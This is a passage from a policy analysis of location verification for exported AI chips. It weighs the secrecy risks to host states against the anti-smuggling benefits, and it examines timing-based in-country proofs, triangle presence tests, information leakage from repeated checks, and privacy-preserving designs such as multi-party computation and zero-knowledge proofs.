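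As the reply says, operating data can reveal a lot. According to Converge Digest, Fleet Intelligence collects data including each GPU's utilization, power draw, temperature and faults. If the archive reported all this, an analyst could see its workload jump on the night of a coup in a nearby country and guess what the agency was listening to. A monthly check of the archive's approximate location would not reveal this.

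But it matters who has the data. An operator that measures its own power consumption can keep the figures in-house. Fleet Intelligence does send them to Nvidia, but its use was voluntary until November 30, 2026, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to have chosen it. For a commercial cloud company that already uses the software, a location check may well add little to what Nvidia receives. The archive has sent Nvidia nothing so far, so everything it was required to report would be new.

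The comparison also treats location and operating data as alternatives, but Nvidia's tool collects both. The CAIS Action Fund defends software that would only confirm a chip's approximate region. Nvidia is requiring some foreign providers to use a fleet management system that confirms the region as well as performing other functions. An observer learns little about a state's secrets from a power reading without a location, or from the location of a chip that might be idle, but can combine the two to learn what a particular site is doing. Customers have some protection because Nvidia has published the program's source code, so they can check what it sends. A separate tool that sent only the location would protect them better.

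### Which threats need a location

The most direct form of coercion is a threat to reveal a secret. Suppose the American government knows about the archive and wants Varland's vote at the United Nations. It could threaten to publish the building's location or to give it privately to the neighbor. Varland would have to move 16,000 chips or accept the risk.

A government that makes such a threat loses its leverage once it publishes the location, and other buyers then learn how their own records might be used. Transformer reports a concern that governments suspicious of tracked chips could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips were far behind in quality and scale in 2025. A government that wants to keep selling chips therefore has good reason not to blackmail its customers, at least openly.

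Other threats depend on controlling what the target needs to buy.

| Threat | What it requires | What location records add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reveal a secret site | The location and evidence of the site's purpose | Possibly everything |
| Sanction a company | A name and legal grounds | Evidence that ties the company to particular chips |
| Refuse further chips | Control of supply | At most a justification |
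| Withdraw a license | A rule that requires one | A way to choose the site whose loss would hurt most |

Remote disabling would be a still stronger lever, but it is a separate function that a location check does not need.

A supplier can cut off chip shipments to China without anyone having to locate a Chinese data center. Nvidia halted H200 shipments to China, as Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports, and buyers with approved orders could not get the chips.

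However, threatening to cut off supply puts less pressure on a state that has already bought the chips it needs. Varland's 50,000 chips would keep working if the American government stopped further sales, and Varland would suffer only as those chips aged or its rivals bought better ones. Knowing the archive's location would remain useful for threatening Varland for as long as the archive stayed there.

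### Southeast Asia under the November rules

The American government put heavy pressure on Southeast Asia in November 2026, and most of it did not require knowing where chips were. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* reports that from November 19, exporters needed a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, although qualifying companies headquartered in the United States were exempt. Data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain licenses. On November 24, the American government blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore company under investigation for alleged smuggling, and six related entities. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia responded by having data center operators told not to host the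 seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services.

The prospect of new controls frightened lenders. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that by November 13, before the rule came out, bankers were saying that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in its worst case, economic growth could be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027 if data centers suffered six months of disruption and a quarter of ongoing construction was postponed. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that second finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan played down the effects and promised "We will comply".

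Supporters of location verification could argue that it would have made this pressure more targeted. The CAIS Action Fund argues that a government unable to track chips must either restrict whole regions or tolerate smuggling. This is a fair criticism of a rule that makes honest operators in five countries apply for licenses because others might smuggle. Verified locations could have given Malaysia a better case for an exemption.

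Location verification would have helped much less with the other half of the rule, which concerned remote use. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, and a location check would correctly report that they were where they belonged. As TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, knowing where a processor is does not establish who is using it. A government worried about remote use will therefore ask for customers' names as well, which is more dangerous than a location check for a ministry that secretly rents computing power. Nvidia has already begun asking cloud companies for assurances that restricted companies will not use its chips remotely, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

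Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds makes some third-country sites visible to American auditors. A provider in Johor may have to prove where its chips are, while a nearby American company does not. Both cases are awkward for the host government, because American law already reaches the American company. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how auditors will check locations. Nvidia also hasn't said whether providers must install the location software on older machines, according to *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Until Nvidia clarifies this, governments can't tell which facilities in their countries will be affected.

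Malaysian ministers have so far presented disclosure as a way to protect their country's reputation. But they made their promises before Nvidia's announcement, and those promises concerned licenses and smuggling, not American auditors holding a list of Malaysian sites. The trade ministry said it had no details yet about operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, told The Straits Times that this was understandable, because confidentiality agreements bind most operators and those that only rent out space may not know who ultimately uses the machines. He wants a secure and confidential reporting system that would let the authorities identify the affected facilities without exposing commercial secrets. A host government with such a system could answer some American questions itself and keep the detailed list at home, but Washington would have to trust its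 answers.

### China's objections

China's best-known objection to chip tracking came on July 31, 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market and had just received permission to sell it there again. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down chips was mature. It told Nvidia to provide supporting documents, citing three Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

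The statement named no experts and described no particular flaw. Nvidia replied on its blog that its chips contain no back doors, kill switches or spyware. Two weeks later, the Reuters report on hidden trackers gave the Chinese side better evidence. It suggested that American officials were willing to track exported hardware in secret, though it did not confirm the regulator's claim about the chips themselves.

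In *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, the state media outlet CGTN compares the Chip Security Act with the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to read messages. The American government promoted the Clipper chip in the 1990s but gave it up after public opposition. CGTN also mentions PRISM, the surveillance program that Edward Snowden exposed, in which American intelligence agencies obtained data from large technology companies. CGTN asks whether buyers of American chips would truly own them, and warns that hackers could take over any tracker.

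The CAIS Action Fund responds that the Clipper chip required special hardware and let officials read private communications, whereas location software could run on existing chips and would not reveal what they compute. This addresses concerns about the content of communications, but the software would still reveal part of the secret for a state trying to hide the site itself. Critics of the Clipper chip also feared that criminals and spies would exploit an access route built for the police, and a store of location records raises a similar concern. PRISM is a more useful comparison for deciding who should hold the records, because it shows that American intelligence agencies can obtain data held by American companies.

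The bill does not require a remote kill switch, but it leaves companies free to add one. CGTN is therefore wrong that the bill provides for one, and the CAIS Action Fund goes too far when it says that the bill forbids kill switches.

Nvidia had argued that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but this defense has become weaker since 2025. A provider that must now run the once-optional software to satisfy Nvidia can still inspect it, but no longer has much control over whether to use it. Nothing published about the tool supports the fear that it could shut chips down remotely, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 cautions its readers against mistaking it for a built-in GPS tracker or an off switch.

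In 2026, Chinese officials complained mostly about access to chips. In July, Beijing denounced American chip controls as a threat to global supply chains after US lawmakers moved to add three measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On November 17, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new licensing rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the newspaper that the rule turned American export controls into control over other countries' digital infrastructure. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same day (The Business Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). On December 3, after Huang admitted that smugglers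 had taken Nvidia chips to China, the Foreign Ministry said only that it did not know the details and that its position had not changed (Hindustan Times, *China says ‘not aware of specifics’*).

Beijing has commercial reasons to make American chips look untrustworthy, since it is trying to replace them with Chinese ones, but its security complaint could still be valid. The American government would be just as unwilling to let a Chinese manufacturer keep a list of where the Pentagon's chips are, and it closed the site in Wyoming over a more speculative danger. However, the complaints of November 2026 are about licenses and supply, so dropping location verification would not address them.

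## Proofs that reveal only a region or a country

A list of chip locations is much less useful to a spy if it gives only a country for each chip. If every record for Varland's 50,000 chips read only "Varland", the neighbor would not know which district to search or which engineers to approach. A coarse location proof deliberately shows only a large area, such as a region, and an in-country proof shows only that a chip is inside a named state. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that one advantage of on-chip checks over inspections is that the checks may reveal only a chip's general location.

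### Four claims about a chip

Varland could prove that a chip is within a certain radius of a declared point. With a radius of 80 kilometers, for example, the point could be 50 kilometers from the archive and the circle would still contain the building. Varland would then have to keep that point permanently, because a second circle with a different center would narrow the chip's possible location to the area where the two overlap. This kind of proof can also expose a chip's move to another city, even within Varland.

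Varland could instead reveal only each chip's region. The verifier would notice moves between regions, but it would also learn how many chips each region has, which can reveal a secret site. Suppose the neighbor can estimate the number of chips in known buildings to within a factor of 1.4, about as well as Epoch AI estimates power. If a region's known buildings hold *N* chips, the archive's 16,000 could be mistaken for an estimation error only if they are no more than 0.4*N*, so *N* has to be at least 40,000. Varland's commercial data centers hold 34,000 in total. However Varland draws its regions, the archive's region will have more chips than its known buildings can account for, even allowing for estimation error.

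An in-country proof avoids this problem. The verifier learns that all 50,000 chips are in Varland, but a seller's government with good license records already knew the total. The proof would also reveal whether any chip had left for another country, friendly or not.

The least demanding claim is that a chip is outside a forbidden country. The chip could still be in most of the world, so this claim can't reveal that someone has resold it from Varland to another permitted buyer abroad. The claim also has to be proven separately for each forbidden country. In the Tokyo example from IAPS, a quick reply to Osaka rules out China, but IAPS concedes in a footnote that the chip could theoretically be in North Korea. IAPS considers this extremely unlikely because North Korea is so poorly connected to the internet, which is a sensible judgment but doesn't follow from the speed of light.

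### The in-country rule

Suppose a landmark server is *d* kilometers from the nearest foreign soil. A reply that takes *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 100*t* kilometers of the server. If 100*t* is less than *d*, the whole circle is inside the country or off its coast, and so is the chip. The rule is therefore:

*t* < *d* / 100

IAPS gives a rough version of this rule for forbidden countries, where *d* is the distance to the nearest one. Proving that a chip is in Varland can require a faster reply, because Varland's border may be closer to the landmark than any forbidden country is. Varland's capital is 700 kilometers from the nearest forbidden country, but suppose it is only 250 kilometers from the neighbor's border. The time limit then falls from 7 milliseconds to 2.5. The archive's replies to the capital take 4 milliseconds, so they prove that its chips are outside forbidden territory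 but not that they are in Varland. To prove that they are in Varland, the country needs a landmark closer to the archive.

Each of the three landmarks around the archive gets a reply in 1 millisecond, so any one of them could prove that the chip is in the country if that landmark is more than 100 kilometers from the border. Its timing would place the chip within a circle of 31,400 square kilometers. Timings from the other two would narrow the area to 830 square kilometers without strengthening the proof of country. A verifier that only needs to know the country should therefore stop after the first sufficient reply.

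Indirect cable routes make the rule harder to satisfy. If a signal takes *k* times as long as it would in a straight fiber, a chip passes only when it is within *d* / *k* kilometers of the landmark, so the area the landmark covers shrinks by a factor of *k*². The speed limit that Ye and colleagues cite for real paths implies that *k* is nearly always at least 1.5. At 1.5, a landmark covers only 44 percent of the area that the simple rule suggests. Signing time that the verifier cannot subtract shrinks the area further.

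| Landmark | Nearest foreign soil | Time limit | Reach with straight fiber | Reach if *k* = 1.5 | Reach if *k* = 1.5 and signing takes 0.1 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center of a round country of 9 million sq km | 1,690 km | 16.9 ms | 1,690 km | 1,130 km | 1,120 km |
| Varland's capital | 250 km | 2.5 ms | 250 km | 167 km | 160 km |
| Gdańsk | 100 km | 1 ms | 100 km | 67 km | 60 km |
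| Central Singapore | About 15 km | 0.15 ms | 15 km | 10 km | 3 km |

Some chips whose owners report their location truthfully will fail the check even far from a border. An unsigned technical outline that builds on the IAPS study warns that internet providers in less developed regions may send domestic traffic through points abroad. A chip could then be 50 kilometers from a landmark and still reply as slowly as one in another country.

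### Large states, Singapore and Gdańsk

In the round country of 9 million square kilometers, a single landmark at the center could be used to verify any chip within 1,130 kilometers. The verifier would learn only that the chip is somewhere in the country, which is what an in-country proof is supposed to show. The remaining 56 percent of the territory is a ring about 560 kilometers wide along the border, where chips would need other landmarks.

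How close those landmarks must be follows from the same rule. Take a chip *b* kilometers from the border and a landmark *y* kilometers from the chip. The landmark cannot be more than *b* + *y* kilometers from foreign soil, because that is the length of a trip from the landmark to the chip and on to the border. With *k* = 1.5, the chip passes only if:

1.5*y* ≤ *b* + *y*, so *y* ≤ 2*b*

If a chip is *b* kilometers from the border, the landmark must therefore be within 2*b* kilometers of it, and the proof places the chip within a circle whose radius is at most 3*b* kilometers. The radius can be up to 300 kilometers for a chip 100 kilometers from the border, but at most 30 kilometers for a chip 10 kilometers away, which gives an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. Slower routes shrink the circle further. If signing takes 0.1 milliseconds and the verifier can't subtract that time, a chip less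 than 10 kilometers from the border cannot pass.

This is awkward for Varland if the archive is near the border. Even if Varland and the verifier both acted in good faith, an in-country proof would narrow the archive's position to a district if the verifier knew which landmark the proof relied on.

Singapore is an extreme case because no part of it is far from Malaysia or Indonesia. IAPS lists Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers apart, as an example of population centers near a border. The example understates the difficulty of proving that a chip is in Singapore, since the Malaysian state of Johor, which also has many data centers, is across a narrow strait. With a limit of 0.15 milliseconds, a landmark in central Singapore would cover only part of the island, and a slow signature could use up most of the limit. Proving that the same chip is not in China would be easy. China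 is nearly 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply within 19 milliseconds would be enough.

A proof that a chip is in Singapore would already reveal its location fairly precisely, because the whole country covers about 735 square kilometers. That is less than the area to which three landmarks narrowed the archive's location.

Gdańsk has more room, but it is close to forbidden territory in Russia. With a limit of 1 millisecond, a landmark in the city covers a radius of about 67 kilometers. The 1-millisecond limit is based on the distance to the city of Kaliningrad, but the Russian border is closer, so the real limit would be stricter.

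By the calculation above, a landmark 200 kilometers farther from Russia than one in the city could barely verify a chip in Gdańsk, if the route were good. Its circle would have a radius of 300 kilometers instead of 100, and so nine times the area. A designer worried about secrecy would place landmarks as far from the border as the cables allow, but designers worried about smuggling tend to place them close to it. The outline based on the IAPS study recommends more landmarks near the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas. For sites close to a forbidden country, it also suggests adding GPS signals that are hard to fake, but a site that used GPS to prove its country would also reveal its address.

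### Testing presence inside a triangle

A verifier can also test whether a device is inside an area without first estimating its position. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) describes one way to do this, called client presence verification. The triangle experiment that Abdou and van Oorschot later summarized used this method. They and Matrawy designed it for websites that restrict services such as gambling or video streaming to certain places.

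The method compares areas to test whether a device is inside a triangle formed by three verifying servers. If each side of the triangle is 300 kilometers long, its area is about 39,000 square kilometers. Lines from the device to the three servers form three smaller triangles. If the device is inside the large triangle, the smaller ones fill it exactly, so their areas also add up to about 39,000 square kilometers. If the device is 100 kilometers outside the middle of one side, they add up to about 69,000. A total clearly larger than the large triangle's area therefore shows that the device is outside.

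The servers use the delays themselves as the lengths of the sides, without converting them into real distances, and compare the device's delays with those between the servers. If congestion slows the whole region, all the sides grow together and the comparison still works.

To measure the delays, each server sends the device a signed timestamp, which the device must forward to the others. Suppose the trip from server A through the device to B takes 7 milliseconds, from A to C takes 8, and from B to C takes 9. The one-way delays must then be 3 milliseconds for A, 4 for B and 5 for C. Each trip can go in either direction, and the servers keep the faster time because congestion probably affected it less.

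The servers repeat the test many times and accept the device if a large enough share of the rounds succeeds. They use machines at known locations beforehand to set the required share and the amount of excess area to tolerate. In one example, a machine inside a triangle of 230,000 square kilometers passed 84 percent of the rounds, while another less than 50 kilometers outside it passed 20 percent.

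A device only 10 kilometers outside the 300-kilometer triangle would be hard to detect because it would increase the total area by just 8 percent, which a slightly indirect route could hide. When Abdou and colleagues included machines close to the edges, their servers wrongly rejected 13 percent of the machines inside and wrongly accepted 7.3 percent of those outside. These rates fell to 2 and 1 percent when they left out inside machines that were closer to an edge than a tenth of its length. The servers rejected 97 percent of the false claims from machines more than 200 kilometers from their claimed locations.

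For AI chips, these errors would affect many chips at once. All 16,000 chips in the archive share the same cables, so they would probably all pass or all fail. A 2 percent chance of wrongful rejection would therefore mean a small chance that the whole archive appeared to have left the country, rather than 320 suspicious chips scattered around Varland. A failure of the whole archive could bring inspectors to the site.

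Triangles also do not match the shape of a country. If a triangle crosses the border, a device abroad can be inside it. If all the triangles stay within the border, they may leave gaps along it where honest devices cannot get a proof. Abdou and colleagues suggest covering a place near the border with several overlapping triangles and accepting a device only if it passes the test for each one. This works if the area common to all the triangles lies within the country. But that area is smaller than any one of the triangles, so the proof reveals a device's location more precisely near the border, as it does with circles.

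APNIC's *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018), also by Abdou, describes a related method for locating servers. Three verifiers surround the server's claimed location, and each pair tests whether the server is in a circular region between them. In about 200 trials, the verifiers wrongly accepted no claims and wrongly rejected 2.4 percent. These results are promising, but 200 trials are too few to rule out a false acceptance rate of a percent or two.

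An official who sees only "accepted" learns that the device is somewhere in the triangle, and the largest triangle in the experiment covered 500,000 square kilometers, nearly the size of Spain. The operators of the three servers can learn more because they also have the delays. If the device's delay is 1 millisecond to server A and 4 milliseconds to servers B and C, it is probably much closer to A. The method was designed to stop people from lying about their location, not to hide an honest person's location from the server operators.

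### How yes-or-no answers add up to a location

A verifier that receives only yes-or-no answers learns little about a chip's location from one answer, but it can learn far more by repeatedly changing the question.

Suppose a chip is somewhere in a country of 9 million square kilometers, and the verifier can choose each question so that the answer rules out half of the remaining area. After *n* answers, the area is:

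9,000,000 / 2ⁿ square kilometers

Nine answers narrow a chip's location to about 17,600 square kilometers, less than the area of a circle with a 50-mile radius. Seventeen answers narrow it to 69 square kilometers, about the size of a small city.

Timing measurements would be too imprecise to answer all seventeen questions, because cable detours blur them and a yes-or-no answer can't reveal more than the timing behind it. The best published result for a machine with an AI chip, by Alpay and Alpay, narrowed its location to a circle with a radius of 44 kilometers, an area of about 6,100 square kilometers. Eleven well-chosen questions would be enough to match that. A verifier that asks enough questions can therefore locate a chip nearly as precisely as it could with the raw timings.

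The verifier could use simple questions to recover roughly the measurements that the yes-or-no format was supposed to withhold. It could ask whether a landmark got a reply within 8 milliseconds, then try 4 or 12 depending on the answer, and keep halving the interval. If the true time is between 0 and 16 milliseconds, six answers give it to within a quarter of a millisecond, which is 25 kilometers in fiber. Eighteen answers do the same for three landmarks.

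Repeating the same test can also reveal a chip's usual reply time. If the limit is 4 milliseconds and the chip passes 60 percent of the time, its usual reply time must be close to 4 milliseconds. Client presence verification computes a fraction of this kind, between 0 and 1, before its final decision, and a verifier that saw this score could guess how close a device was to the edge of the triangle. The in-country rule does not need a score because a single reply that is fast enough proves the claim, so the verifier can make 100 attempts and learn only whether at least one succeeded.

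Varland should therefore insist on fixing the landmarks, the time limits and the number of questions before the checks begin. Under the in-country rule, each landmark's distance from the border determines its time limit. A landmark 250 kilometers from the border has a limit of 2.5 milliseconds. A limit of 1 millisecond would test whether the chip is within 100 kilometers of the landmark, which is more than the verifier needs to know to confirm the country.

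Adding landmarks can reveal more about a chip's location, even if each landmark has only one fixed limit. On a flat map, *n* circles divide the plane into at most *n*² − *n* + 2 pieces, which is also the maximum number of patterns of yes-or-no answers. Twenty landmarks allow up to 382 patterns. If these divided 9 million square kilometers evenly, each would cover about 23,600 square kilometers, not much more than the 50-mile circle. The leak is much smaller if the verifier learns only whether the chip was within the limit for at least one of the twenty landmarks, but someone still has to combine the answers without passing on the individual ones.

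IAPS expects that any network of landmarks would need periodic revision as internet traffic changes, so fixing everything in advance would make the system work less well. But each new landmark or limit also lets the verifier ask a new question about a chip's location. A verifier that made one well-chosen change a month would have its seventeen answers in less than a year and a half. An agreement could allow such changes but cap the number of answers the verifier can get about each chip, restarting the count only when the chip moves.

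The verifier has good reason to want repeated checks, because a single proof on delivery day would not show where the chip was a month later. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the researcher Jacob Feldgoise says an effective method must be repeatable, as well as verifiable, accurate and secure.

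A verifier can, however, repeat the same question, and the parties can fix the number of questions without fixing their dates. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the act allows "periodic" on-site audits when they should be random or at very short notice, since owners could otherwise move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, is writing about inspections, but the same reasoning applies to the timing of location checks. Varland could agree to answer one fixed question every month on a day it cannot predict. A series of yeses would then add nothing to what the first one revealed, and a no would still give the verifier a reason to investigate.

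### What a coarse proof misses

A coarse proof can detect the diversion of chips to restricted countries, which export controls are mainly meant to stop. In an IAPS example, a Japanese company resells a chip to a buyer in Shanghai. A signal takes an average of 24.24 milliseconds to travel one way from Shanghai to the landmark in Osaka, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometers from Osaka and can no longer prove that it is outside China. IAPS rightly treats this as grounds for an investigation, because a chip in Japan with a poor connection could fail in the same way.

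A proof that reveals only a chip's region or country can still be useful. Feldgoise told Tavenner that in his team's simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. He also said that timing has serious limitations and that inspections would be a useful supplement. But he describes the benefit as flagging chips outside their "intended locations", and a check that reveals only the country can flag far fewer of those than one that reveals the city.

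Someone can misuse a chip without taking it abroad. Suppose a company in Varland sells 2,000 of its chips to the intelligence agency, which moves them 300 kilometers to the archive. Every in-country proof succeeds before and after the move. A regional proof would reveal the move only if the archive is in a different region. If the agency leaves the chips where they are and takes over the room, no location check, however precise, will reveal the change.

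American lawmakers also want to control such transfers. An August 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), would require location verification before a chip is exported or "in-country transferred in a foreign country". The committee version of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, also covers transfers within a country, but its mechanism only has to show whether someone has diverted a chip "to destinations of concern". A proof that a chip is still in the same country could meet that requirement without revealing that a bank had sold it to an army in the same city.

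The difference would matter most for chips sold legally to China. A Chinese buyer could easily prove that its chips were still in China, but the proof would be almost useless, because the American worry would be that a company had passed them to the military. Only a much finer location check or an inspection could address that worry. According to the outline based on the IAPS study, China's national firewall and network structure would probably cause long delays and unexpected routes, which would make a finer check harder there. The outline does not treat this as a serious problem, because its aim is only to confirm that chips have stayed in permitted countries.

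Coarse proofs also don't show how an owner groups its chips. Fifty thousand successful in-country proofs could come from one cluster of 50,000 chips or from 500 clusters of 100. They therefore don't help a regulator find an undeclared training cluster or help a treaty partner limit the computing power at one site. For inspections under an agreement, Scher and Thiergart describe the main goal as making sure that declared chips do not leave their data centers. That requires a declared location, which a state with a secret site is trying to avoid giving.

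No location check detects remote use, such as a Chinese company's rental of chips in Malaysia. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. The amendment by Huizenga (2026) would have officials study mechanisms that show whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. Timing could help show that a chip was diverted, but not that it was illegally accessed.

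| Event | Within 80 km of a declared point | In a named region | In a named country | Outside a forbidden country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export to a forbidden country | Yes, unless the circle crosses the border | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Export to a permitted country | Yes, unless the circle crosses the border | Yes | Yes | No |
| Move to a distant military site in the same country | Yes | If it is in another region | No | No |
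| Move to a military site nearby | No | Only across a regional boundary | No | No |
| New user, same building | No | No | No | No |
| Thousands of chips gathered at one site | An unusual total, if many come from outside the circle | An unusual total, if many come from other regions | No | No |

The table assumes that the timings are good enough to support each claim and that the owner has not found a way to defeat the check.

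Varland's choice of column depends on what it is asked to prove. If the American government only wants to know that the chips have not gone to a forbidden country, the last column is enough, and Varland has no reason to offer more. If the American government also wants to stop transfers to Varland's military, it needs one of the first two columns, though even these would miss a company that sells its chips to an agency next door.

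### The 50-mile radius

Supporters of the Chip Security Act describe a check that places a chip in an area between the size of a city and a country. The CAIS Action Fund defends "verifying a chip remains within a 50-mile radius" as reasonable, but it also says the software's only function is to confirm a chip's "approximate geographic region to counter smuggling". A 50-mile check reveals much more than confirming a region may require.

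In a country of 9 million square kilometers, a circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 1/450 of the territory. If the verifier only needs to know whether the chip has left the country, it learns far more than necessary. In Singapore, the same circle covers about 27 times the country's area and includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so it cannot prove that the chip is in Singapore.

Providing the circle everywhere would also be expensive. A radius of 50 miles (about 80 kilometers) requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, and with *k* = 1.5 the chip has to be within about 54 kilometers of a landmark. Covering all 9 million square kilometers would take more than 1,000 landmarks, at least twice as many as the largest worldwide network that CSIS priced. The real number would be lower because most data centers are near large cities, but a rural site like the archive might have no landmark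 close enough. Checking for smuggling would take only the several dozen landmarks that IAPS estimated for the whole world.

A proof that locates chips only to within 50 miles protects a site from spies better than one that reveals its address, but less than one that reveals only its country. It would hide a building in a metropolitan area with a dozen data centers. Around the archive, the neighbor would have to search an area about 24 times larger than in the earlier example, but the power demand of 16,000 chips would still rule out most of the buildings there.

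Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already identify which country chips are in for customers who run it. Some foreign cloud providers now face Commerce Department audits, but CBS News does not report how precise the chip locations must be. If the auditors only need to know that the chips have not gone to China, the country would be enough.

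## Keeping the measurements themselves from the verifier

An auditor who is told only that the weather archive is in Varland learns almost nothing about where in the country it is, but someone had to time the archive's replies to produce that answer. The operator of the three landmark servers around the archive may send the American government only the name of a country, but keep logs of each reply's delay, network address, arrival time and signing key. The delays alone narrow the archive's position to an area of 830 square kilometers. Reporting only the country therefore doesn't protect Varland from people who run the servers or break into them.

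Distance bounding, a related technique for short distances, has the same gap. According to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026), Brands and Chaum introduced it in 1994 to stop attackers from relaying signals, a trick that works on contactless payment cards and wireless car keys. A car sends its key a series of challenges and times the replies. If the key may be at most a distance *d* away, signals travel at speed *c* and the key needs time *p* to respond, the car can accept an average reply time of up to:

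2*d* / *c* + *p*

The car must measure the delay to apply the limit, even though the driver sees only whether the door opens. To hide a delay from the verifier, Varland has to change either what the timing reveals or who does the timing.

### Slower replies

The simplest change is for Varland's chips to wait before they reply. Suppose all three landmarks around the archive are 250 kilometers from the border, so that a reply within 2.5 milliseconds proves that a chip is in Varland. The archive's chips normally take 1 millisecond. If they wait another 1.4 milliseconds, their replies take 2.4 milliseconds and still pass. Waiting can only make a chip look farther away, so the proof of country remains valid. But the radius of each circle grows from 100 kilometers to 240, and the area where all three overlap grows to about 84,500 square kilometers, roughly 100 times the original.

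This works only where the chip has time to spare. A chip near a border has to reply almost as fast as it can, so its delay reveals more about its location. The landmark operator might also find a router on the archive's network that replies without waiting, and time that instead.

### Who runs the landmark servers

Varland could run the landmark servers itself and keep the logs. The American government would then have to trust Varland to report the servers' locations and the delays honestly. The government could check the servers' locations from its own landmarks, since those locations don't need to be secret, but it would still have to rely on Varland's report of the archive's replies.

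A neutral operator would be easier for the verifier to accept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the ideal as a trusted third party that carries out inspections and shares only high-level findings, but says it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all major powers would trust. Varland would also have to trust the operator to protect its logs from spies.

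Varland could instead give the three landmarks to three operators, who combine their results without showing each other their data. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation. Suppose operators A, B and C each write down 1 if the archive's reply came within the limit and 0 if it did not. Each operator splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and gives one to each of the others. If A has a 1 and the others have 0, the pieces might look like this:

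| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's number | 58 | −31 | −26 | 1 |
| B's number | 12 | 44 | −56 | 0 |
| C's number | −7 | −9 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 4 | −66 | 1 |

Each operator announces only the total of the pieces it holds. The three totals add up to 1, so everyone learns that one landmark got a fast enough reply, but not which one. Real schemes use numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so that no piece reveals anything about the number it came from.

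However, each operator can still use its own delay to draw a circle of 31,400 square kilometers. Pooling their delays would shrink that area by a factor of 38, so the arrangement protects Varland only as long as the operators don't collude. Three American cloud companies would be a poor choice, because the same court order could force all of them to share their delays.

### A device that both sides have vetted

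Landmark operators learn less if the chip's side does the timing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could measure the chip's location and report only whether it is in an allowed area. To do this by timing, the processor would send a random number to a landmark server, wait for the server to sign and return it, and compare the delay with the limit. If each side sends only one message, the server's operator sees a request arrive but cannot measure the round-trip time.

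The processors could also combine their results. Varland might send one statement that at least 49,500 of its chips are in the country, instead of 50,000 separate answers. The verifier would not learn which chips had failed to answer, or whether all of them were in the same building.

Both sides have to trust the device. The verifier needs it to have an accurate clock and a secret key that Varland can't extract. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting that key the main security problem for remote location checks. Varland needs to know that the device sends nothing except the agreed answer. The proposed solution is to publish the whole design, let every party inspect it, and monitor the factories that make the device. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its keys.

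No such device is ready for use between rivals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures as an open research problem. They expect that states will be able to evade such checks until there is substantial progress.

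### Zero-knowledge proofs of location

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Formally, "nothing else" means that a computer given only the fact that the statement is true must be able to produce messages that the verifier cannot tell apart from the real ones. The verifier therefore learns nothing more from the real messages, because it could have produced equally good ones itself.

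Verifiers can infer a chip's location from when its replies arrive, even if the replies are encrypted. *Private proofs of when and where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the timing look the same wherever the chip is. The method divides the area where the chip could be into points. If the archive used this method, it would first commit to an encryption key that it could not change later. The verifiers would then send challenges covering every point, and the archive would send an encrypted reply for each one, timed to arrive when a reply from that point would.

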